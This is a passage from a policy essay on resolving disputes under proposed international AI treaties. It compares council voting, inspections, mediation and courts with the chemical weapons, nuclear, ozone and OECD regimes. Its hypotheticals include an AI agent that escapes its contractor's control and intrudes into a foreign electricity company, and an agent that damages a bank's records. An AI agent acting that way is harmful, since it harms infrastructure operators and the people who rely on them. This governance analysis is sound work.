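4. If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make China give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

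Under Article XII, Protective Actions include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. But the attacker needs only "credible evidence" of a serious violation, not a finding by the council, which reviews the action afterwards.

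Under MIRI's draft, each member state controls its own use of force, which weakens the argument that a council should judge breaches because it controls the use of force. MIRI hopes that short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but concedes that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The deadlines apply only to the accused state's replies and to access for inspectors. Article XI sets no time limit for the council, so a dispute could remain there while the disputed training run continued.

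### Could an accused power block a finding?

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closely related to MIRI's draft. The two have nearly identical dispute procedures but very different councils.

| | MIRI draft | Draft on the book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The United States and China, which may admit others | Fifteen: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two years |
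| To approve an inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| To find a breach | Consensus | Majority |
| Inspection team | Accuser and accused must both approve it | Same |
| Inspections in one state | At most 20 a year, unless the council changes the limit | Same |
| Review of Protective Actions | The council, by consensus | The council, by majority, with a report to all members |

On the two-member council, an accused power could block both an inspection and a finding of breach. The MIRI draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, which presumably include these, and it does not exclude the accused from voting. Excluding the accused would not help, because the accuser would then be the only judge. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could also veto a finding that the attack was disproportionate. States without a seat have no veto, so the council could discipline France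 or India whenever the United States and China agreed.

MIRI chose this arrangement deliberately, writing that it reflects "the underlying geopolitical realities" and that the rules will be easier to adapt if few states have to agree. A veto would also protect a violator less than it seems to, because the technical staff must give both powers all the information they receive, and each power runs its own verification effort. American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval for every declared training run above 10^22 operations before it began. If China broke the rules, it could therefore block a formal finding, but it could not easily keep the United States from learning about the violation or responding to it. In a dispute between the two powers, the council would mainly give them a chance to talk before either acted, much as the joint commissions did in the Cold War.

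No member of the fifteen-member council has a veto, so eight votes could approve an inspection of an American or Chinese site. However, the council needs two-thirds of its members present, so an accused power and five allies could prevent a meeting by staying away. A rule that counted absent members as present would solve this. A government that refuses entry or rejects every proposed inspector is harder to overcome. Both drafts call for lists of approved inspectors, which would help if states had to raise their objections before a dispute arose. The drafts could also let the council treat a refusal as evidence of a breach, which neither does now.

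### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Both drafts borrow heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs it through a conference of all the members, an Executive Council of 41 of them and a professional staff, the Technical Secretariat. Under Article IX, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, due within 10 days. MIRI halved this to five days because digital developments spread so quickly, and thinks even that may be too long.

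The accuser can also send its question through the council, which passes it on within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask for more and have a group of experts examine the available information. After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner in urgent cases, the accuser can request a special session of the full conference. MIRI's draft has no equivalent step for a dispute that stalls in its council.

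Deadlines do not guarantee useful answers. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* was still demanding that Russia respond "comprehensively" to questions put to it under Article IX.

A state can skip the questions and demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. MIRI says it modelled its inspections on these, but its draft reverses the most important rule, that an inspection needs no approval and is very hard to stop. Under the draft, an inspection cannot begin until both powers agree.

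No challenge inspection appears ever to have taken place. The OPCW stays prepared for one and reports on its progress, most recently in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). But governments did not request one even as evidence of chemical attacks in Syria mounted. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019), who worked for the OPCW for 13 years, suggests that they feared the political risks, and that a botched inspection could have damaged the procedure itself. He also notes that after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain hinted that Russia had an undeclared chemical weapons programme but never formally raised this as a breach. Open Nuclear Network (2024) similarly concludes from the chemical and biological weapons treaties that formal requests for clarification make a dispute very public,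 and so harder to resolve than it would be behind the scenes.

A formal right to inspect may still deter cheating, since a government can't be sure it will go unused. But 29 years without an inspection must weaken that effect, and the same might happen under an AI treaty with the same rule. Routine inspections would help, because sending inspectors would no longer imply an accusation.

Judges have only a small role under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XIV lets states take a dispute about the treaty's meaning or application to the International Court of Justice, but only by mutual consent. The council or the conference can ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Neither route displaces the procedures for dealing with non-compliance. Trapp explains that the drafters did not want states to use a legal dispute to get around those procedures.

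The Convention is vague about who finally decides whether a state has broken it. Some negotiators thought each member state should decide for itself, and others expected the council to decide. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the council has this power. A finding needs the votes of two-thirds of all council members, or 28, so a bloc of 14 can prevent one. For its first 15 years, however, the council worked almost entirely by consensus, and critics accused it of a "culture of deferral".

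The council's patience worked well when the United States and Russia failed to destroy their chemical weapons by the final deadline of April 2012. Koplow (2013), in *Train Wreck*, called this "a blatant transgression of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions". In 2011, after more than a year of negotiation, the members had decided that destruction should continue on a published timetable, with regular reports and visits. Their decision used the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble, and did not mention sanctions. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. A court could have declared both in breach, but its ruling would not have sped up the building of destruction plants. The outcome also depended on the breach being open and both governments wanting to end it, and neither condition would hold for a secret AI project.

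Syria was the harder test for the council. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and the OPCW's council adopted it. A joint OPCW and UN mission removed the declared stockpile in about a year. Reports of new attacks followed. When UN-backed investigators blamed Syrian forces for some of them, Russia used its Security Council veto to block an extension of the investigators' mandate. In the OPCW's council, Iran and Russia proposed a decision that questioned the investigation, and the United States and three other states proposed one that blamed Syria, but the council could not agree on either.

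The conference of all the members, where no state has a veto, eventually broke the deadlock in June 2018, when 82 states voted to have the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Syria lost its voting rights in April 2021 after the investigators blamed its government, as TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* reports. The attacks that led to the penalty took place four years earlier.

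### Nuclear safeguards and the arbitration clause

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its model agreement with those states, INFCIRC/153 (1972), divides the work between arbitrators and a council more clearly than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The council is the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors.

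If the Board finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, paragraph 19 allows it to report the state to the UN Security Council and take measures such as suspending assistance. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance". Under paragraph 20, the state and the Agency must consult about the agreement's interpretation or application if either asks. Paragraph 21 gives the state the right to raise such a question with the Board and take part in the discussion.

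Under paragraph 22, unresolved disputes go to three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. The paragraph excludes any "dispute with regard to a finding by the Board under paragraph 19" and any dispute over action the Board takes because of such a finding. A state could therefore arbitrate over who pays for certain inspections, for example, but it could not use arbitration to delay a report to the Security Council. No state appears to have used the clause.

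The standard in paragraph 19 could be very useful for AI. The Board only has to find that inspectors cannot rule out diversion, not prove that it happened. An AI council with the same standard could act against a state that hid a data centre's records, without proving what the chips had computed. That seems fair when the accused state holds nearly all the evidence. But methods for verifying how chips are used are still immature, so inspectors might also be unable to rule out a violation at a site that complied. The council could then accuse almost any state, and would choose which ones for political reasons.

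The Board's record gives some grounds for that worry. In November 2003 the IAEA's director general reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The Board criticised Iran but did not declare it non-compliant until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and the Board expressed concern without making a finding of non-compliance. The quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated, so there was a case for leniency. But the Agency had no published definition of non-compliance that other governments could use to judge what conduct would qualify.

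The IAEA's Board can reach a decision over the opposition of major powers. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. MIRI says its proposed council emulates this Board, but a council of two members that needs consensus has little in common with it.

### The Iran deal's clock

In the 2015 nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal's dispute procedure had a time limit at every stage, and its drafters found a way round the veto in the Security Council.

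A complaint went first to a Joint Commission of the participants, which had 15 days to resolve it. Any participant could then refer it to the foreign ministers for another 15 days. The accuser or the accused could also ask for a three-member advisory board, either alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. Each side appointed one member, and the third was independent. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider it. The process took 35 days unless the participants agreed to extend a stage.

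A complainant that was still dissatisfied could decide for itself that the problem amounted to "significant non-performance". It could then stop honouring its own commitments or notify the Security Council. Under Resolution 2231, notification started a further 30-day period, after which the earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto, which usually protects the accused state, favoured the accuser.

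Disputes over inspections had a separate timetable. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared site and could not agree on terms with Iran within 14 days, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had 3 days to carry it out. The advice needed the support of only five of the Commission's eight members, so Iran, Russia and China could not block it together. Critics in the United States strongly criticized the 24-day total as long enough to hide evidence. It would be far too long for a data centre, where an operator could delete files in minutes.

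The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits a year later. In August 2020 the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions too. Most Security Council members replied that a state that had left the deal could no longer use its procedures, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's enrichment of uranium far beyond the agreed level. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of fifteen votes. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also won only four votes. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

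Russia and China said this was unlawful. They argued that the three European governments had not properly completed the dispute procedure before going to the Council. They also said that the Europeans had broken their own commitments by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift, and so could not claim rights under the deal. The Europeans answered that they had begun the procedure in January 2020 and that years of talks had not brought Iran back into compliance. In October, Iran, Russia and China jointly told the UN that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions had expired.

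As its designers intended, the clock prevented Iran's friends from stopping the return of sanctions. But with no veto to fight over, the dispute moved to whether the accusers had been entitled to start the clock. Nobody neutral ruled on that, and the advisory board does not appear to have met at any stage. An AI treaty could let a judge or a small panel certify, within a few days, that the accuser had followed the required steps. Governments that would never let a court rule on their weapons programmes might accept one that only checked procedure. Such a panel would have been harder to find for the other Russian and Chinese argument, because whether the Europeans had kept their own promises was itself a disputed question of compliance.

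### Fact-finders and a council of interested parties

A council's members include the accuser, the accused or their allies, so some of them are judging their own case or an ally's. In the OPCW's council, most governments' views on Syria matched their alliances. Excluding the two parties from the vote, as the Convention does for challenge inspections, removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. Elections can help a little more, as when Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's council in 2023, but both AI drafts give the leading powers permanent seats.

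Defenders of councils reply that the members can leave the facts to independent investigators and keep only the political decision. Trapp describes how this is supposed to work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors break the question of whether a state violated the treaty into technical questions, such as whether a sample contains sarin, and answer them with methods that other laboratories can reproduce. The council then decides what the answers mean and what to do about them. For this to work, the inspectors must take no instructions from governments, have legal immunity and use validated methods. Inspectors under an AI treaty could have independence and immunity as soon as the treaty took effect, but developing validated methods will take research.

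Independent findings limit what a council can plausibly say, even if they cannot force it to act. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the director-general to send the report of a challenge inspection to every member state, so the other members would know if the council ignored it. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors pass only relevant information to the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. If the two preferred to keep a violation quiet, other members might never hear of it. Sending every inspection report to all members, with sensitive technical details removed, would take little effort and make it riskier for the two to agree to hide a violation.

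Investigators also depend on governments. They may not be able to start work unless a government asks. In an October 2025 statement, the OPCW's director-general reminded the council that his staff cannot start an investigation under the Convention, even when there are credible allegations of chemical weapons use. Governments can also remove the person in charge. In 2002, under American pressure, OPCW members dismissed the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, and an international administrative tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

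Funding is another weak point. *Chemical Security Is National Security*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that in October 2026 a new director-general warned that the OPCW might have to cut core activities because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time. MIRI's draft would make this problem worse because only members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget. At the start, either the United States or China could leave the inspectors without enough money by withholding its share. This would be harder if all members contributed, as they do in the draft on the book's website, and if a year's budget were kept in reserve.

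Even well-funded inspectors can miss a great deal if the accused controls the territory. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened the country to inspectors. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that the declared programme covered 26 sites and that more than 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical munitions. Syria began destroying them in August and has since regained its rights in the organisation, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. A tribunal would have had the same difficulty finding those weapons. But the OPCW's staff had doubted Syria's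 declaration since 2014, and a council that could act on such doubts, as the IAEA's Board can under paragraph 19, would not have needed to find the weapons first.

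## The case for mediation and help before judgment

The Assad government appears to have hidden its chemical weapons deliberately, and an offer of help would hardly have made it declare them. Supporters of mediation think such cases are unusual. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly break treaties because the text is unclear, because they lack the money and officials to carry it out, or because the change takes longer than the negotiators expected. Sanctions do little about these problems, whereas a clearer rule, a grant or a new timetable might solve them.

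AI agreements will probably produce many breaches of this kind. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with wording that the company called ambiguous. For governments, limited capacity is a bigger problem than ambiguous wording. Most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator, and many lack even basic data protection rules, according to *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva. A government in that position could fail to report a prohibited training run because none of its officials knew about it.

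Accusing a company can also deprive a judge of evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit tells its engineers to stop speculating in writing and sends every question through its lawyers. Since 1976, American aviation has addressed this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed well over a million reports. An AI developer has more to lose than a pilot, though, and might want a firmer promise of leniency before reporting its own mistakes.

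George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the best-known reply to Chayes and Chayes in 1996, arguing that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. The more a treaty requires, the more a state gains by cheating, and the more enforcement the treaty needs. If they are right, mediation suits a duty to report AI incidents much better than a strict limit on training, which would require a leading AI power to give up a great deal.

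### What a mediator does

Suppose an AI agent running on servers in one country gets into the computers of an electricity company in another. The incident channel that the United States and China have planned would let two governments discuss this, but it would not provide a neutral third party. Suppose they then ask a retired diplomat to mediate, with an engineer to advise her.

The mediator would probably start by meeting each side alone. The first government might admit that a contractor lost control of the agent, and say it fears sanctions if it acknowledges this openly. The second might tell her it mostly wants to be sure the intruder is gone, and would give up its claim for compensation to get that. Neither would say this in front of the other. She can't pass on what she hears without permission, but she now knows a deal is possible, and she can ask each side what it would do if the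 other offered a certain concession.

If two governments are close to agreement but neither will move first, the mediator can send both the same proposal and ask each for a confidential yes or no. If both accept, they have a settlement. Otherwise, the mediator tells them only that there is no agreement, so a government that said yes does not weaken its position by revealing how far it would go.

For a longer agreement, the mediator might use a single negotiating text. Sides that write rival drafts tend to defend their own wording, so the mediator writes one draft herself, asks both sides what is wrong with it, and revises it until she can't improve it further. American mediators did this at Camp David in 1978, where Egypt and Israel agreed on the framework for a peace treaty after thirteen days and about 23 drafts.

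If the two governments still disagree about what the agent did, the mediator can help them set up a joint investigation. They choose the investigators together and agree in advance on the questions, the records each side must hand over, and whether the answers will bind them. Keeping blame out of the questions helps. "Does the agent still have access?" is easier to agree on than "Who attacked us?", and the electricity company needs that answer sooner.

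Candour depends on confidentiality, so mediation rules generally stop each party from later using the other's offers and admissions as evidence. The rules usually do not protect documents that existed beforehand, because otherwise a developer could keep an incriminating log out of evidence by producing it during the mediation.

### How the ozone treaty handled Russia

The Montreal Protocol (1987) phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as CFCs. Its members adopted a procedure for non-compliance provisionally in 1990 and in final form in 1992. An Implementation Committee of ten states examines each case. The members elect these states from all regions for two-year terms. Another member or the treaty's secretariat can bring a case, and a state can bring its own case if it has tried in good faith to comply and finds that it can't. The committee looks for an amicable solution and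 recommends measures to the members' annual meeting, which can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by the start of 1996, with narrow exceptions. Russia's economy had collapsed and its factories were not ready. In 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in stating that they might not meet their obligations. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, which the members adopted that December, records that the committee treated the statement as a self-report. It also notes that Russia was complying in 1995 but probably would not in 1996, so the committee was working on the breach before it happened.

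The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (1995) shows that Russia and Bulgaria were then members of the committee and attended its August meeting. The procedure lets a member take part in the discussion of its own case but bars it from helping to write or adopt the recommendations.

The December decision combined help with fairly strict conditions:

- Russia had to supply details by the end of January 1996 on its political commitment to a phase-out plan, how the plan would proceed and how it would enforce the trade rules.
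- It had to report every year on its progress and on its trade in the chemicals.
- It could export them to certain other former Soviet states, including Belarus and Ukraine, but had to make sure that those states did not re-export them to other members of the treaty.
- The members recommended international aid. If questions arose about Russia's reports or conduct, payment was to depend on settling them with the committee.

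Russia objected to the limits on its trade, but the other members adopted the decision anyway.

As expected, Russia broke the treaty. In 1996 it consumed 13,955 tonnes of the chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, and no exemption covered any of it. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* records this figure and Russia's belief that it would remain in breach until at least 2000. The members did not respond with sanctions. They had already noted Russia's "considerable progress" in the Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*, and they continued to review the case each year.

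Much of the remaining progress came from funding. Donors working through the World Bank agreed to compensate the Russian producers for closing, on top of $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*, the head of the UN Environment Programme said the closures would remove half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, another group of ozone-depleting chemicals. Russian production of CFCs ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

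The case is good evidence for offering help before judgment, though the help came with a threat to withhold it. Russia had little reason to lie, because it had admitted the problem, it gained no military advantage from making refrigerants, and other countries were willing to pay for the solution. A poor country that wants to monitor its data centres but can't afford to would be in a similar position. The comparison doesn't hold for a rich country that secretly trains a banned model, since no donor could easily pay it enough to stop.

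An AI treaty could easily copy the self-report, in which a state reports its own breach. Both of the draft treaties that would ban superintelligence start their dispute procedures when one state raises concerns about another. But a government that discovers an illegal training run on its own territory needs a way to say so and ask for help before its rivals find out. The treaty could reward this by ruling out sanctions, at least the first time, for a breach that a state reports promptly and ends.

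### Complaints to the OECD's contact points

Mediation can also reach companies that have not signed any agreement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, first issued its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976. They are government recommendations on responsible business, including human rights and consumer protection. Each of the 52 participating countries must have a National Contact Point, a government-run office that promotes the Guidelines and, since 2000, has handled complaints about companies operating in or from its country.

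An interested person or group from any country can file a complaint, so the campaigners who accused developers of ignoring their safety frameworks could file one without a contract or a right to sue. If the contact point decides that the complaint deserves further examination, it offers mediation. It then publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations and, in some countries, a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines. The contact point cannot order a company to pay or to change anything.

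Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). Individuals filed 71% of them. The offices closed 56 cases that year, of which they had rejected 26 at the first stage and accepted 30. Seven cases ended in an agreement. More companies came to mediation than the year before, but it succeeded much less often:

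| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases that went to mediation | 32% | 40% |
| Mediated cases that ended in agreement | 57% | 25% |
| Cases without agreement in which the company had declined mediation | 59% | 39% |
| Average length of a concluded case | 35 months | 29 months |

A quarter of the mediated cases would be about three, so the figure of seven agreements can be right only if some were reached without formal mediation. The OECD does not explain the difference. The success rate may have fallen partly because more companies attended, since those that once stayed away are probably harder to satisfy. With so few cases, the drop may also be due to chance.

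A refusal to mediate does not always end the matter. In 2021 an alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber, but the two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. Four years later the office found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three respects. One was how it deactivated drivers' accounts, and here the office pointed to the particular risks of decisions made by algorithms. This is probably the published case closest to a dispute about AI, but it concerned working conditions on a platform rather than the safety of a model.

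The main criticisms are that the offices perform inconsistently and have too little power. OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), from a network of civil society groups, says that some countries' offices perform better than others. It also says that voluntary standards alone do not make companies behave responsibly, and calls for binding regulation. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* reports an earlier criticism that most offices were reluctant to judge a company that refused to take part. Some offices have since become more willing to issue findings. In 2025 they did so in seven concluded cases, all against the company, but only seven of the 52 offices have issued any findings in the past three years.

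They are also slow, and follow-up is weak. The average case takes about twice the recommended 12 to 14 months. Contact points planned to check on 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on recommendations in only six. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, the contact point reported what each side said and drew no conclusion.

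There appears to be no publicly known complaint to a contact point about the safety of an advanced AI model. The information and communication sector, which includes AI companies, accounted for 13 of the complaints in 2025, but the OECD does not name an AI developer among its examples. ClientEarth and another non-profit brought a complaint against OpenAI in December 2026, but it concerned greenhouse gas emissions and went to the UN Human Rights Council. The UN can question the company but cannot bind it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces human rights complaint over climate emissions*.

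A safety complaint would now have a reasonable basis. Governments extended the Guidelines in 2023 to cover the development of technology as well as its sale and use, according to the OECD's *Recoding our understanding of responsible business conduct in science, tech and innovation* (2023). In 2026 the OECD added guidance on how companies, including developers, should identify and address the harms of AI. The campaigners wanted the guidance to list the risks in more detail, but OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* recommends citing it in complaints.

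Contact points might also accept complaints about Chinese developers. China does not adhere to the Guidelines, but the French contact point accepted a complaint about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer, because the company sold products in France. Shein took part in mediation, which failed, and then disputed the contact point's finding against it.

### A ruling that failed in the Beagle Channel

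Governments usually try mediation before they ask for a ruling, but Argentina and Chile asked for the ruling first. Both claimed Picton, Lennox and Nueva, three small islands at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration under the formal authority of the British Crown, with five judges of the International Court of Justice as arbitrators. The award, which Britain announced in May 1977, gave all three islands to Chile.

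Argentina declared the award void in January 1978. Direct talks failed, and by December its military government was preparing to invade. Days before Christmas, Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, and Argentina and Chile both accepted. The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, travelled between Buenos Aires and Santiago until the two sides signed an agreement in Montevideo on 8 January 1979. In it, they asked the Pope to mediate and promised not to use force and to return their troops to their earlier positions.

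The islands mattered to Argentina largely because of the sea around them. A state that owns an island can claim the waters and seabed beyond it, and Argentina feared that Chile, a Pacific power, would gain a large zone in the Atlantic. The arbitrators had no authority to divide the sea, because the two governments had asked them only about the islands and the channel. The Pope's team could deal with both the islands and the sea. In December 1980, the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share rights in much of the sea. Chile accepted, but Argentina never did.

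The mediation then stalled for about three years. Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, and an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, replaced the military government at the end of 1983. He wanted a settlement and put the terms to a vote, in which about four-fifths of voters approved them. The two countries signed a treaty at the Vatican in November 1984 that gave Chile the islands and Argentina most of the disputed sea. The treaty also commits them to conciliation, and then arbitration, in future disputes.

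Mediation could succeed here because the loser wanted something that the tribunal had no power to give. The ruling was still useful, since the treaty kept the arbitrators' allocation of all three islands. Both countries were Catholic and trusted the mediator, who had no interest in the islands. He also kept them talking until a government that preferred a compromise came to power, a change that no mediation technique could have guaranteed.

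An AI dispute could take a similar course. Suppose a tribunal rules that a state's data centre exceeds a treaty limit, and the state rejects the ruling because it fears falling permanently behind. A mediator could combine closure of the site with access to shared research or a later review of the limit, which a tribunal with authority only over the breach could not offer. Unlike a disputed sea, however, the state's AI could advance during the talks. Six years of mediation would be useless if the data centre kept running, so the first agreement would have to stop the training, as the Montevideo agreement stopped the armies.

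In a smaller case, a company also settled after a non-binding ruling. In 2022, after mediation failed, the UK contact point found that Bonsucro, which certifies sustainable sugar, had breached the Guidelines when it readmitted a Thai company accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. The parties returned to talks in January 2025, after the office followed up with them, and later reported an agreement.

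### The mediation organisation in Hong Kong

States that want a mediator have usually asked a government or a religious leader, as Iran and the United States did when they turned to Algeria in 1980. Since October 2025, they have also been able to ask the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong, the first intergovernmental body devoted solely to mediation. China led its creation. According to Africanews' *International Organization for Mediation launches in Hong Kong* (2025), states began signing its founding convention on 30 May 2025, and the convention took effect on 29 August, after eight had ratified it.

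By late November 2026 the convention had 47 signatories, and 19 states had fully joined, including China, Pakistan, Kenya, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, according to IOMed's *Basic Documents*. Neither the United States nor its main allies have signed. RTHK's *IOMed marks first year with 47 signatories* (2026) reports that all 16 states that were full members in September took part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

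The organisation accepts disputes between states, between a state and a foreign person or company, and between private parties in international commerce. IOMed's *Scope of Cases* requires all parties to consent, either before or after the dispute arises. States that have not joined IOMed may also use it. So a government could ask it to mediate with a foreign AI developer, at least over a commercial or investment dispute, if the developer agreed.

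Members can exclude whole categories of dispute. China has excluded its WTO disputes, and Venezuela has excluded disputes that affect its vital interests. Myanmar excludes anything "it considers inappropriate", and a government with a secret AI programme could use the same wording to keep disputes about it out of mediation. If a dispute between two states involves a third, the third must also consent. An American complaint about a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia might therefore need Malaysia's consent.

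IOMed has announced one settled case, a shipping dispute between a Chinese and a Singaporean company over a chain of charter contracts. Its secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, could say little more because of confidentiality, according to The Standard's *HK mediation body sets sights on space economy* (2026). No case between states is publicly known. Cheng has discussed specialised panels or procedures for shipping, aviation, commodities and the space economy, but apparently not for AI.

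The neutrality of the International Organization for Mediation would be in serious doubt in a dispute between the United States and China. China designed it partly in reaction to the 2016 South China Sea award, and Brookings' *The purpose and promise of China’s International Organization for Mediation* (2025) says other countries may not see it as impartial. The United States sanctioned its secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, and other officials in 2020 over the suppression of dissent in Hong Kong, where she was then justice secretary.

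The list of mediators would not reassure the US government much. Each member can name five of its own nationals to the panel for disputes between states, and the organisation's Governing Council can add ten more. Only Nicaragua, Kenya, Myanmar, Pakistan and Kiribati had named anyone by late April 2026, according to QOSHE's *The International Organization for Mediation Is 1 Year Old* (2026). The requirements for the panel cover law, diplomacy and politics, but not technical knowledge.

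These doubts matter less for mediation than for a court, because either side can walk out of mediation. But each side tells a mediator things it would not tell its opponent. An American official is unlikely to describe a weakness in the US power grid to an institution he suspects of sharing it with Beijing. IOMed looks more useful for a dispute between two of its members, or between one of them and a Chinese developer, provided the complainant trusts it to treat a Chinese company like any other.

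### Delay, secrecy and the people outside the room

A developer that is profiting from a disputed model has an incentive to prolong mediation. It can attend each meeting and ask for more time to study each proposal without ever refusing one. The contact points' average of 29 months is longer than the time between several generations of AI models. A mediation clause therefore needs a short deadline, after which the complainant can go to arbitration or court without the developer's permission. The settlements in the Bangladesh Accord cases suggest that talks go faster when a ruling is close. The clause could also require the developer to suspend the disputed activity during mediation, although fewer developers would sign it.

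Confidential settlements also give later parties no guidance. If xAI and its critics had privately settled their argument over the 50% limit on dishonesty, another developer would still not know whether it could ignore its own limit when it thought the risk was low. If such disputes were repeatedly settled in private, a rule could stay ambiguous for years. The ozone treaty's members avoid this by adopting their decisions publicly, and the contact points publish a final statement even when mediation fails. A mediator in an AI dispute could keep the offers secret and still publish the agreed reading of the rule.

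The most serious objection to mediation is that a settlement can leave people outside the talks in danger. Suppose a developer's agent damages a bank's records because of a flaw that affects every customer, and the developer compensates the bank in return for its silence. Both parties are satisfied, but the agent is as dangerous as before, and a hospital that also uses it is not told about the flaw. Governments can make similar bargains. Two AI powers might each agree to overlook the other's breach of a safety limit in return for a trade concession, even though a resulting accident could harm countries that never saw the deal.

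Private parties generally cannot sign away a public authority's power to enforce the law, so a regulator could still act if it knew about the flaw. Legislators could ensure that it knows by requiring developers to report serious safety problems whatever a settlement says. WTO rules offer a partial model for disputes between states. Members that settle a formal trade dispute must notify the others of the terms, any member may raise objections, and the settlement must be consistent with the underlying agreements. An AI treaty could adopt the same rules, with technical secrets removed from the notified terms, and declare void any settlement that relaxes a safety limit without every member's consent.

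## The case for regulators and public courts

The hospital that nobody told about the flawed AI agent would do no better in arbitration, because it would not be a party there either. Supporters of public enforcement base their case on outsiders like this hospital. A duty to keep a model from helping with cyberattacks protects everyone an attack might reach, most of whom have never dealt with the developer. If the developer owes its duty to all of them, supporters argue, two private parties should not be able to choose who judges a breach or settle it between themselves.

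A public authority can act without anyone's consent to protect people who don't know they are in danger. If it judges badly, voters can replace the politicians responsible for it, and legislators can change the law it applies. Neither group has that kind of control over arbitrators. This control matters most when the dispute is about whether a safeguard was good enough, because someone must decide how much risk the public should bear.

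Owen Fiss, an American law professor, made a well-known version of the argument in *Against Settlement* (1984). He argued that judges are public officials whose job is to explain and enforce the values in a law, which is a larger job than settling a dispute between two parties. Every other developer could read a published judgment on an AI safety law and learn what the law requires.

However, the argument depends on what the law says. Under California's SB 53, a judge would often interpret the developer's own framework. The EU AI Act puts the main duty in the statute and gives officials more ways to enforce it.

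### The European Commission's powers

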